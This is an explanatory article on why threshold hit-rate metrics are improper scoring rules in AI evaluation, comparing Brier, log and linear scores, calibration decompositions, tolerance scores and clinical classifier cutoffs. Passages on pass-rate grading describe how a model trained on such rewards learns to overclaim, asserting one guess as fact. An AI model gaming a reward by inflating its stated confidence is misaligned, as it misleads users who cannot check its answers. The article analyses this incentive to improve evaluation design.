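# Threshold hit-rate metrics as improper scoring rules in AI evaluation

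## Scoring rules and what makes one reward honesty

Evaluations of AI systems commonly count each output as a success or a failure and report the share of successes. When success means clearing a fixed cutoff, such as matching a reference answer, that share is a threshold hit-rate metric. It is easy to compute and read, but it doesn't measure the system's confidence. Suppose a language model answers a factual question, and the best estimate supported by the information inside the model is a 70% chance that the answer is right. The model could state 70% beside its answer, or 99%, or no figure at all. The evaluator's scoring rule determines whether stating 70% is rewarded. Statisticians worked out which rules reward such honest reports long before language models existed.

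A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of marking, which lets developers compare systems. Anthropic uses "grader" to mean the logic that scores some aspect of a system's performance on a task. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a grader turns each output into a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The same formula can therefore score a benchmark and supply the reward in training, where a flaw in it can directly shape the model's behaviour.

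### Proper and strictly proper

A scoring rule is a formula S(q, y) that assigns a number to a stated probability q once the outcome y is known, where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. S is a reward, so higher is better. The Brier score and the log loss, defined below, are penalties, so lower is better.

Let p be the model's actual belief that its answer is right. If it states q, the score it should expect is

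S̄(q, p) = p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

The rule is proper if stating the belief itself does at least as well as stating anything else:

S̄(p, p) ≥ S̄(q, p) for every p and every q.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting the true belief p gives a better expected score than any other report q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) state this definition for forecasts of any kind, from yes-or-no events to probability distributions, in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the technical report behind their 2007 journal article. They trace the idea to I. J. Good in 1952 and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

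A rule can be proper without being strictly proper. A rule that always awards five points is proper, since honesty does no worse than any alternative, but it gives a model no reason to be honest. Both properties concern the expected score, which is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the model believes each one to be. A model that honestly states 70% and turns out to be right would still have scored better on that question by stating 99%.

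### Three scores and a model that is 70% sure

The best-known strictly proper rule comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters often had to choose between ignoring the scoring system and letting it determine their forecasts, by "hedging" or "playing the system". It was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to work out the weather. He proposed that forecasters state probabilities and be penalized by the squared error. His original formula added the squared errors for every category, including both rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2. For two outcomes, the usual version now keeps only one of the two equal terms, (q − y)², and runs from 0 to 1.

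The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability reported for the actual outcome, so a report of q scores ln q if the answer was right and ln(1 − q) if it was wrong. Its negative is the log loss. Gneiting and Raftery credit the log score to Good's 1952 work as well.

A third formula, the linear score, looks more natural than either. The score is the probability placed on what happened, which is q for a right answer and 1 − q for a wrong one. High confidence scores well when the answer is right and poorly when it is wrong, which seems to be what an evaluator would want.

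For the model that is 70% sure, the expected Brier score is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3, the penalty for not knowing the answer for certain, and no choice of q can reduce it. The squared term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only at q = 0.7. The expected linear score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which increases with q up to q = 1.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log loss (lower is better) | Expected linear score (higher is better) |
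|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.580 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.660 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.696 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.700 |

Under the Brier score and the log loss, the model does best by stating 0.70. Under the linear score, it does best by claiming certainty, and reporting 0.70 honestly lowers its expected score by 0.12 points. Jolliffe and Stephenson's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* writes the linear score as a penalty |y − q| and shows that claiming certainty is the best strategy at every belief except exactly one half. A forecaster should state 1 if they think the event more likely than not, and 0 if they think it less likely. The paper defines hedging as stating anything other than one's true belief, so by this definition the linear score nearly always rewards hedging.

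Specialists have mistakenly proposed scores much like this one. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1999 proposal by Wilson, Burrows and Lanzinger to score a weather forecast by the total probability it placed near the observed value. This rule resembles the linear score and is also improper.

The two strictly proper scores have the same best report but penalize deviations from it differently. Stating 0.99 instead of 0.70 adds about 0.08 to the expected Brier score, whose worst possible value is 1. It adds about 0.78 to the expected log loss, which has no upper limit. A single wrong answer stated at 100% makes the total log loss infinite. How much this difference matters in training is an empirical question, which the section on forecasts of real events discusses.

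### Why convex curves produce honest scores

Scores based on squares and logarithms reward honesty, and the plain probability does not, for a geometric reason. For a fixed report q, the expected score S̄(q, p) is a straight line in the belief p, running from S(q, 0) at p = 0 to S(q, 1) at p = 1. The curve G(p) is the expected score of a forecaster who honestly reports the belief p. If the rule is proper, no report beats the honest one, so the line for report q never rises above the curve and touches it at p = q. A curve that has such a line at every point is convex, meaning that it bends upward like a bowl. If the curve has no straight stretches, each line touches it at only one point, and the rule is strictly proper.

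The construction also runs backwards. Draw any smooth bowl over the interval from 0 to 1, take the tangent at q, and read off its height at the two ends:

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q),  S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q).

The convex function G(q) = q² − q gives a score of −(1 − q)² if the event happens and −q² if it doesn't, which is the Brier score with its sign reversed. The function q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) gives the log score. Each strictly proper rule corresponds to a different strictly convex function, and each such function gives a rule, so an evaluator has many to choose from.

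According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterized the proper rules for finitely many outcomes in 1956. Savage's 1971 article made proper rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, and the representation of scores by convex functions is often named after him. Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version of the result for general outcomes.

A convex honest-report curve does not guarantee that a scoring rule rewards honesty. The linear score's curve, p² + (1 − p)², is convex, but at a belief of 0.7 its slope is 0.8, while the line for the report 0.7 has a slope of 0.4. The line therefore crosses the curve instead of being tangent to it, so other reports can have a higher expected score than the honest one.

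The zero-one score gives a forecast 1 if the outcome it rated more likely came true and 0 otherwise. Its curve is the larger of p and 1 − p, a V with straight arms. Gneiting and Raftery class this score as proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has the same expected score for any report above 0.5.

The expected penalty for a small misreport depends on how sharply the expected score curves around the forecaster's belief, p. The Brier score has the same curvature at every belief, so it penalizes a misreport of a given size equally everywhere. The log score's curvature is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), so the penalty for a very small misreport is about 21 times as large at a belief of 99% as at 70%. An evaluator who cares about the difference between 99% and 99.9% has a reason to prefer the log score, while one who worries that a few extreme reports will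 dominate the average has a reason to prefer the Brier score.

Turning the bowl upside down gives a measure of uncertainty that peaks at 50–50. The log score corresponds to Shannon entropy, the standard measure in information theory, and the Brier score corresponds to Gini impurity, which is used in decision trees. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) uses this pairing in a system that chooses which survey questions to ask a person. The system picks questions that reduce the chosen measure of uncertainty, and the matching score then provides a principled test of its predictions.

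### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score averaged over many questions mixes together different virtues. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated them in 1973. Group a model's answers by the probability it stated. Suppose group k holds nₖ of the N answers, all stated at qₖ, and a share aₖ of them turn out right, while a is the share right overall. Then the average Brier score B is

B = REL − RES + UNC, where

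REL = Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − qₖ)²,  RES = Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)²,  UNC = a(1 − a).

REL, which Murphy called reliability, measures how much the stated probabilities differ from the observed frequencies; despite the name, zero is the best value. RES (resolution) measures how much each group's observed frequency differs from the overall average, and higher is better. UNC (uncertainty) depends only on how often the answers were right.

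Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives the decomposition with little more than subtraction. Replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed in its group improves the Brier score by REL. Replacing each one with the overall share a instead gives a Brier score of UNC, which is worse than the score from the first replacement by RES. The same subtraction works for other scores, and Bröcker had already proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper score has a decomposition of this kind.

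Three hypothetical models illustrate the terms. Each answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Model A states a confidence of 0.7 on every question. Model B states 0.9 on 500 questions and gets 90% of them right, and states 0.5 on the other 500 and gets half of them right. Model C splits the questions into the same two groups as B but states 1.0 for the first group and 0.8 for the second.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
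|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| REL | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| RES | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| UNC | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the claims it makes at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. AI researchers usually summarize calibration with the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

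Neither calibration error nor AUROC can replace a proper score. Model A has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Model C has the same AUROC as B although it overclaims on every question, because AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities. AUROC therefore doesn't reward a model for stating 70% instead of 99%, provided it ranks its answers correctly. On calibration, Brier noted that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies did not show how useful the forecasts were, since one also had to know how often the forecasts were near 0 or 1.

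Zhu and Ebert, writing for weather forecasters, point out that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. A developer who has watched Model C for a while can read its "100%" as 90% and its "80%" as 50%, and C then scores 0.17, the same as B. Reinterpreting Model A's forecasts doesn't help, because they don't distinguish one case from another.

Murphy's three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only when each group contains a single stated value, but analysts often pool nearby values into bins. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe showed in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that binning requires two further terms to account for variation within the bins. For 4,928 forecasts of whether Pacific sea temperatures would be above normal, the sum of the usual three terms exceeded the true Brier score of 0.19 by as much as 25%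 when there were few bins. The reliability term was zero with one bin and grew as the number of bins increased. The Brier score itself needs no bins, but calibration error depends on them in much the same way as the reliability term, so two published calibration errors are comparable only if the researchers grouped the answers the same way.

When y records whether the model's own answer was right, the uncertainty term (UNC) depends on the model's accuracy and is largest when accuracy is 50%. A model that gets every answer wrong and states 0% confidence each time earns a perfect Brier score of 0, so the score rewards honest confidence but does not by itself reward knowing the answer.

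Some evaluators try to put Brier scores on a common scale by dividing by the score of a simple reference forecast. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that this "skill score" stays proper if the reference comes from separate data. If it comes from the same sample of outcomes, the skill score is proper only in the limit of a large sample. They also proved that no proper score in a wide class, which includes Brier and log, can give every constant report the same expected value. On the 700-out-of-1,000 questions above, always stating 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25 and always stating 0.7 gives 0.21, though neither report distinguishes one answer from another. No single Brier score therefore marks the absence of skill. They suggest checking whether a forecaster beats the best score an unskilled one could get. For a model with 70% accuracy, that score is 0.21, and Model C scores worse than that even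 though its reports distinguish its stronger answers from its weaker ones.

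## What a score with a cutoff rewards

The Brier and log scores change gradually as the stated probability changes. A score with a cutoff is 0 for any output that doesn't clear the cutoff and 1 for any that does. Such a score is improper when some other report has a higher expected score than the honest one. Critics often call all scores with a cutoff improper, but under the most common one, an exaggerated report only ties with the honest one. Whether another report can beat the honest one or only tie with it depends on what the evaluator compares with the cutoff: the outcome a model names, the probability it states, a number it estimates, or the quality of its work.

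### Naming the likelier outcome

Accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the zero-one score from the previous section, which is proper but not strictly proper. If a forecaster believes the probability of yes is 0.7, a report below 0.5 scores 0.3 on average, while reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 1 all score 0.7.

When reports tie in expected score, any outside pressure determines which one the model gives. Suppose users like confident answers, and their approval adds a bonus of 0.01 times the stated probability. Under the zero-one score, the best report for a belief of 0.7 becomes 1. If the evaluator instead rewards the model with the negative of the Brier score, the same bonus moves the best report only from 0.70 to 0.705.

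Some recent texts call accuracy improper. The university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) do so because they define a proper rule as one that only the true distribution can optimize. Most statisticians call that strictly proper, so the disagreement is about terminology. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) distinguishes proper from strictly proper rules in the usual way but still heads a passage "Why accuracy is not a proper scoring rule". In its example, 80% of the messages in a mailbox are spam. One model gives every message a 0.8 probability of being spam, another gives informative probabilities that vary by message, and both can reach 80% accuracy. The example shows that accuracy fails to separate a useful report from a useless one, but to show impropriety it would need a dishonest report that beats an honest one.

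In *Properization*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) corrected the same mistake in two posts on the statistician Frank Harrell's blog, while agreeing with Harrell that the error rate is a seriously limited measure of performance. They also show how the zero-one score relates to the linear score. In their method, the evaluator takes the submitted forecast as the forecaster's belief, works out the best report for that belief under an improper score, and scores that report instead. Under the linear score, the best report for a belief of 0.7 is 1, so rounding 0.7 up to 1 before scoring turns the linear score into the zero-one score. The forecaster then has no reason to exaggerate, but forecasts of 0.7 and 1 receive the same score.

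*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 345 resolved forecasting questions. Each AI agent submits an answer and a probability, and the headline measure of outcomes is the share of answers that came true. Averaged over six models, that share rose from 58.7% without search to 68.8% when the agents could search articles dated before the forecast. An agent could have given the same answers and raised every stated probability to 1 without changing its headline figure. The paper concludes that agents still struggle to turn evidence into calibrated probabilities. Supporting that conclusion requires the Brier and log scores, which the paper reports only in an appendix.

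Roitman also makes a stronger objection, that accuracy depends on the threshold that turns a probability into a decision. Suppose a filter flags a message only when the stated probability of spam is at least 0.8, and the evaluator gives one point for every correct decision. If a model believes the probability is 0.7 and reports 0.7, the filter leaves the message unflagged and the model earns 0.3 points on average. If it reports 0.8 instead, the filter flags the message and the model earns 0.7 on average, so accuracy at this threshold is improper in the full sense.

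The evaluator can fix the metric by penalizing errors in the ratio that the threshold implies. At 0.8, the penalty for a false alarm must be four times the penalty for a missed spam message. Flagging then improves the expected score exactly when the model's belief is above the threshold, and misreporting that belief can't raise the expected score. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that proper scoring rules are mixtures of such single-threshold scores, so averaging over many cutoffs can recover information that a single cutoff discards.

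### Putting enough probability on what happened

An evaluator who wants to credit only confident knowledge might give a point when the model placed at least 90% on the outcome that occurred. In symbols, with a cutoff c, the score is

S(q, 1) = 1 if q ≥ c, and S(q, 0) = 1 if 1 − q ≥ c,

with 0 in every other case. For c = 0.9 and a belief of 0.7, an honest report puts 70% on one outcome and 30% on the other. Neither reaches 90%, so the report earns nothing whatever happens. A false claim of 90% earns a point whenever the answer turns out right, which is 0.7 points on average. Here the word "improper" fits without qualification.

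| Stated probability (belief 0.7) | Likelier outcome named | At least 0.9 on the actual outcome | At least 0.5 on the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 (tie broken at random) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With a cutoff of 0.9, the score can rank a worse model above a better one. A model that gets 85% of its answers right and always states 85% confidence scores 0, while a model that gets 60% right and always states 90% scores 60%. Yet the first model is more accurate, and its stated confidence matches its accuracy. An honest report does as well as any other only when the model's belief is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

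Lowering the cutoff c to 0.5 or below reverses the incentive, because a report of 0.5 then puts enough probability on both outcomes to earn the point every time. Under a cutoff of 0.5, a model that is 95% sure and reports 95% earns 0.95 points on average, but it would earn 1 by reporting 0.5.

With more than two possible outcomes, the cutoff limits how many of them a model can give enough probability to score. Suppose its beliefs over four options are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the cutoff is 0.3. An honest report scores if either of the first two options is right, so its expected score is 0.7. If the model instead reports a third for each of the first three options, its expected score rises to 0.9. That report omits the model's ranking of those three and gives zero probability to an option the model believes has a 10% chance.

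With any cutoff above 0.5, Brehmer and Gneiting's repair gives the zero-one score again. The best report for a belief of 0.7, for example, is one that clears the cutoff on the likelier side, and the repair scores that report. With a cutoff of 0.5 or less, the best report is always 0.5, so the repaired score is always 1, which is proper but can't distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

Scores without a cutoff can also reward forecasters for overstating or understating their certainty, so an evaluator cannot remove these incentives just by choosing a smooth formula. Brehmer and Gneiting discuss forecasters who state a mean and a variance for an unknown quantity. If the evaluator divides the squared error by the stated variance, a forecaster can always lower the expected penalty by stating a larger variance. If the evaluator adds the stated variance to the squared error, the forecaster does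 best by stating a variance of zero, which means complete certainty.

### Estimating a number within a tolerance

Some evaluations count a single-number answer, which statisticians call a point forecast, as right if it lies within some distance c of the true value. A forecast x therefore scores if the true value lies between x − c and x + c. The best answer is the centre of the interval of width 2c that the forecaster thinks is most likely to contain the true value.

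Take a forecaster who puts 40% of its belief on exactly 10 and spreads the other 60% evenly between 20 and 100. With a tolerance of 2, an answer of 10 hits 40% of the time. The median of these beliefs is about 33. The window from 31 to 35 holds only 3% of the belief, so that answer almost always fails. The mean, 40, does no better. Yet both are better answers if the size of the error matters:

| Answer | Chance of landing within 2 | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
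|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 30.0 | 1,820 |
| 33.3 (median) | 3% | 26.7 | 964 |
| 40 (mean) | 3% | 27.0 | 920 |

If a user planned a budget around the answer 10, the budget would fall short by an average of 50 in the 60% of cases where the answer is wrong. A miss that large gets the same tolerance score as a miss of 3.

The best answer also changes with the tolerance, even if the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. With a tolerance of 8, the best answer is 18, because the window from 10 to 26 is the most likely to contain the true value. This answer scores 44.5% of the time, against 40% for an answer of 10, but the forecaster is certain that the true value isn't 18. With a tolerance of 30, the best answer is 40, which scores 77.5% of the time.

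*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out the general theory behind such examples. A score for point forecasts is consistent for a feature of the forecaster's beliefs, such as the mean or the median, if reporting that feature gives the best expected score. Squared error is consistent for the mean, absolute error for the median, and the tolerance score for the centre of the most likely window. Gneiting also discusses a proposal from medical statistics to accept a predicted survival time if it is right within a factor of two, so a prediction of two months counts if the patient dies between one and four months later. The best prediction is then the centre of the most likely window on a logarithmic scale.

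A simulation in the same paper shows that when forecasters don't know which feature the evaluator wants, their ranking can depend on the error measure. Three forecasters predict a volatile daily asset price 100,000 times. A statistician who knows the process that generates the prices predicts the true mean each day, an optimist always predicts 5, and a pessimist always predicts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist has the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against 0.97 for the statistician. When the error is divided by the forecast, the optimist has the lowest score, at 0.87 against 0.97 for the statistician.

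The statistician loses those two contests because the mean is not the best forecast for either score. The best forecast for absolute error is the median, which is about 0.455 times the mean because rare large prices pull the mean up, so the statistician's forecasts are too high. For the error divided by the forecast, the best forecast is about 2.37 times the mean, so the statistician's forecasts are too low. A forecaster with the same knowledge who gives the best forecast for each score gets 0.86 on the first and 0.75 on the second, and beats everyone on both. A request for a "best estimate" doesn't tell forecasters how they will be scored or which feature to report. Gneiting concludes that an evaluator should either announce the score in advance or name the feature and then use a score that is consistent for it.

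A tolerance of 2 is fair if the evaluator asks for the centre of the most likely four-unit window, but if the evaluator asks for the median, it rewards forecasters for answering a different question. Whether the tolerance score is proper also depends on how it is used. Gneiting proves that any consistent score for point forecasts gives a proper rule for complete probability distributions when the forecaster submits a distribution and the evaluator extracts the relevant feature and scores it. The resulting rule is generally not strictly proper, because many distributions share a mean, a median or a most likely window. Valdenegro-Toro's notes therefore list squared error beside accuracy as "not proper". Squared error checks only the mean, so two forecasters who state the same mean but very different amounts of uncertainty receive the same score.

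A score with a tolerance elicits the mode, the single likeliest value, only in the limit as the tolerance shrinks to zero, as Gneiting points out. He left open whether any score is strictly consistent for the mode itself. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, report that Heinrich (2014) showed that in general none is. They also show that the likeliest interval of a fixed length has a strictly consistent score, and essentially only one. An evaluator who cares about near hits should therefore choose the width deliberately, since it determines which forecast the score rewards.

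Asking for a full distribution does not help if the evaluator credits all the probability placed near the true value. Wilson and colleagues proposed this kind of score for weather forecasts in 1999, as the previous section mentioned. In the example with a tolerance of 2, an honest distribution scores about 0.18 on average. Moving all the probability to 10 raises the average to 0.40, the hit rate of the point forecast 10. The score thus rewards forecasters for replacing the distribution with a single number. Crediting any range that contains the true value has a different weakness, because widening a range can never turn a hit into a miss.

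### Turning a quality grade into pass or fail

An evaluator may grade an essay, a plan or a piece of code from 0 to 1 and count it as a success if the grade reaches 0.7. The cutoff can change which work it is best for the system to produce, even though the definition of a proper score doesn't apply because the system outputs no probability.

Suppose a model can choose between a safe answer that will certainly receive a grade of 0.6 and a riskier one that will receive 0.9 with probability 0.3 and 0.2 otherwise. The safe answer is better on average, because the riskier one has an average grade of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. But if the cutoff is between 0.6 and 0.9, the safe answer never passes and the riskier one passes 30% of the time, so a model trained to maximize its pass rate would learn to choose the riskier answer.

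Such a gamble can take the form of overclaiming. Asked why a program crashes, a model could list several plausible causes and explain how to tell them apart, which would reliably score 0.6. Or it could assert one cause as fact, scoring 0.9 if that cause is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. If the assertion has a 30% chance of being right, it has a 30% chance of reaching the pass mark, while the careful answer always falls short. Averaging the original grades would favour the careful answer, provided the grader values careful answers.

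When a system's average grade is above the pass mark, the metric rewards excessive caution. An answer certain to receive 0.75 always passes, while one with a 90% chance of receiving 1.0 and a 10% chance of receiving 0.6 passes only 90% of the time, despite its higher average of 0.96. More generally, a wider spread of grades tends to raise the pass rate of systems that average below the pass mark and lower it for those that average above it. If grades follow a bell curve, increasing the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.20 raises the pass rate from about 2% to 31% when the average is 0.6, and lowers it from about 98% to 69% when the average is 0.8. A change in consistency can therefore change the pass rate even if average quality stays the same.

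### When a hit rate is a fair measure

These distortions matter only if the evaluator cares about something the cutoff discards, such as how sure the model was, how far off its number was, or how much better the work was than a pass required. Those details don't matter when guessing a password, for example, because a guess that is one character off is as useless as any other wrong guess. If the user wants only a hit and has no use for a report of uncertainty, the share of hits is the right measure.

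The same holds for many tasks in which someone can easily check the result before relying on it. A program that checks mathematical proofs step by step accepts a complete proof and rejects a nearly complete one. The prover's confidence doesn't affect the verdict, and a rejected attempt wastes only computing time. Even the gamble from the essay example makes sense here, because the user can keep a success and discard the failures. If each risky attempt independently passes with probability 0.3, ten of them produce at least one success about 97% of the time, while ten safe attempts at 0.6 produce none.

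Benchmarks rarely make this distinction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found that only one of the influential evaluations it reviewed, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for indicating uncertainty. It also discusses SWE-bench, where models repair real software and automated tests judge the repairs, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A hit rate suits SWE-bench fairly well if developers will test each repair before using it, because a failed repair then does little more harm than no repair. It is a worse guide to everyday use for GPQA, since someone who asks a hard science question usually can't check the answer and needs to know how far to trust it. If developers install software repairs without testing them, the hit rate is no longer a fair measure there either, because a wrong repair can do more harm than none and a warning that the model was unsure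 becomes valuable.

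## Classifiers judged at a single cutoff

In medicine, how a classifier's output will be used often determines which cutoff an evaluator should choose. A diagnostic classifier estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, and a doctor orders a further test or an operation if the estimate reaches a cutoff c. The right value of c depends on how much harm false positives and false negatives each do.

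### How costs determine the cutoff

Suppose a false alarm (treating a healthy patient) does harm A, and a miss (leaving a sick patient untreated) does harm M. If the probability of disease is p, the expected harm is (1 − p)A with treatment and pM without it. Treatment is better when p exceeds A/(A + M), so that ratio is the best cutoff. Only the ratio matters, so the two harms can be scaled to add up to 1, with c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. The same arithmetic links the penalty for a language model's wrong answer to the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile.

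*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and guidelines often recommend advanced surgery when the estimated probability is at least 10%. That cutoff is right if the benefit of advanced surgery on a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of unnecessary advanced surgery. Clinicians from different countries gave cutoffs ranging from 5%, which means accepting 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, to 40%, which means accepting three unnecessary operations for every two cancers treated.

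### What a score at one cutoff can detect

If the cutoff for operating is a 10% probability of malignancy, estimates of 12% and 95% lead to the same operation and receive the same score, whether or not the tumour is malignant. For a given outcome, the score depends only on which side of the cutoff the estimate falls.

A simulation by Van Calster and colleagues shows how much distortion a single cutoff can hide. They generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients with known true risks, about 30% of whom had the disease, and set the cutoff at 10%. One distorted model divided every risk below 10% by ten and pushed every other risk close to certainty, turning 20% into 92%. Its decisions were exactly as good as the true model's, but its Brier score was 0.442, against 0.177 for the true model and about 0.21 for a model that gives every patient the average risk.

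The cost-weighted score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, while accuracy at the same cutoff is improper, as in the spam filter example. In the simulation, the true model's accuracy was 41%. A model that divided every risk below 50% by ten reached 74%, because it treated only about 9% of healthy patients instead of 84%. But it left about two-thirds of sick patients untreated, compared with 3% for the true model, and its decisions cost nearly three times as much.

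The same thing happened with real patients. Researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women. Of these, 434 had malignant tumours, 23% more than the model's probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, which moved more women above the 10% cutoff without changing the order of the patients. The counts after correction in this table are calculated from the error rates they report.

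| ADNEX with a 10% cutoff | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 20 | 7 |
| False alarms | 164 | 269 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| Total cost (0.9 per miss, 0.1 per false alarm) | 34.4 | 33.2 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |

The correction found 13 more cancers but raised 105 more false alarms, which is a slight improvement if missing one cancer is as bad as nine false alarms. Accuracy still fell by ten percentage points. The team fitted and tested the correction on the same women, which makes it look better than it is, but only a little, because it adjusts just two numbers.

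The F1 score, another popular summary, combines the share of flagged patients who are sick with the share of sick patients who are flagged. It also fell after the correction, from 0.82 to 0.76. In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) examined a cancer-detection scenario in which a missed case can be fatal. They found that F1 was highest for a test that raised fewer false alarms, although a more sensitive test was clinically preferable.

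### Averaging over every cutoff

An evaluator who doesn't know which cutoff users will choose can average the cost over all of them. Write D(q, y) for the cost of acting on an estimate q at cutoff c, where y is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one:

D(q, 0) = c if q ≥ c, and 0 otherwise;

D(q, 1) = 1 − c if q < c, and 0 otherwise.

A healthy patient with estimate q sets off a false alarm at every cutoff from 0 up to q. A sick patient with the same estimate goes untreated at every cutoff from q up to 1. If all cutoffs between 0 and 1 count equally, the average costs are

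∫₀^q c dc = q²/2 for a healthy patient, and

∫_q^1 (1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²/2 for a sick one.

Each average loss is exactly half the corresponding Brier score. For example, an estimate of 0.7 for a healthy patient has an average loss of 0.245 and a Brier score of 0.49.

Now give each cutoff the weight 1/(c(1 − c)) instead. The factor c in the cost of a false alarm cancels, as does the factor 1 − c in the cost of a miss, which leaves

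∫₀^q 1/(1 − c) dc = −ln(1 − q) for a healthy patient, and

∫_q^1 1/c dc = −ln q for a sick one.

The log loss gives cutoffs weights that grow without limit towards 0 and 1. The cutoffs between 0.9 and 0.99 together count slightly more than those between 0.5 and 0.9, whereas under the Brier score they count less than a quarter as much. The log loss therefore suits users for whom one kind of error may be much worse than the other.

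The derivation also shows why averaging over cutoffs makes a score strictly proper. If the true probability is p and the classifier reports q, the report leads to the wrong decision at every cutoff between p and q and at no others. A wrong decision at cutoff c adds |c − p| to the expected loss. Integrating over these cutoffs gives (q − p)²/2, half the Brier score's penalty for the same misreport. A single cutoff penalizes only misreports that cross it, but an average that gives some weight to every interval of cutoffs penalizes any misreport.

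The weight on each cutoff is the curvature of the convex curve from the first section at that point, so choosing a strictly proper score means choosing how much each cutoff counts. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) trace the integral form to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), and its interpretation as an average over decision problems to Schervish (1989).

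### How users choose the cutoff

The averages above assume that users trust the classifier's probabilities and set the cutoff equal to c. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) worked out the averages for other ways of choosing the cutoff. They kept all values of c equally likely and doubled the costs, so that the average when the cutoff equals c is the whole Brier score.

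If users keep one fixed cutoff whatever the costs, the expected cost is the error rate, or 1 minus accuracy. If they pick a cutoff at random, it is the average of |y − q|, the linear penalty that rewards claims of certainty. If they ignore the probabilities and use only the order of the cases, leaving a share c unflagged, the expected cost falls in a straight line as AUROC rises. The paper compares two classifiers on the same data:

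| How users set the cutoff | Matching metric | Cost, naive Bayes model | Cost, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | Accuracy | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to c | Brier score | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| To leave a share c unflagged | AUROC | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranks cases better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against the tree's 0.67, but its probabilities are poor. The tree is therefore the better choice for users who take the probabilities at face value, and naive Bayes for those who rely on the ranking. The result also supports using accuracy when a product will ship with a fixed cutoff that nobody adjusts, because accuracy at that cutoff measures the product's expected cost even when costs vary evenly from user to user. Both models still did better when the cutoff varied with the costs.

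### Which metrics researchers report

Flores and colleagues used the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to search 2,610 papers from the 2024 ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health) conferences. The model identified papers with yes-or-no classifiers and listed the metrics they reported. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of those papers at ICML, 61.3% at FAccT and 33.6% at CHIL. AUROC was the most common metric at CHIL, at 78.8%. Strictly proper scores such as Brier and log loss appeared in fewer than 15% of papers.

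Flores and colleagues group AUROC with "top-K" metrics, which suit decisions about a fixed number of cases, such as which K patients get the available intensive-care beds. They argue that most real decisions are made separately and with an uncertain cutoff, so researchers mostly report metrics designed for other situations.

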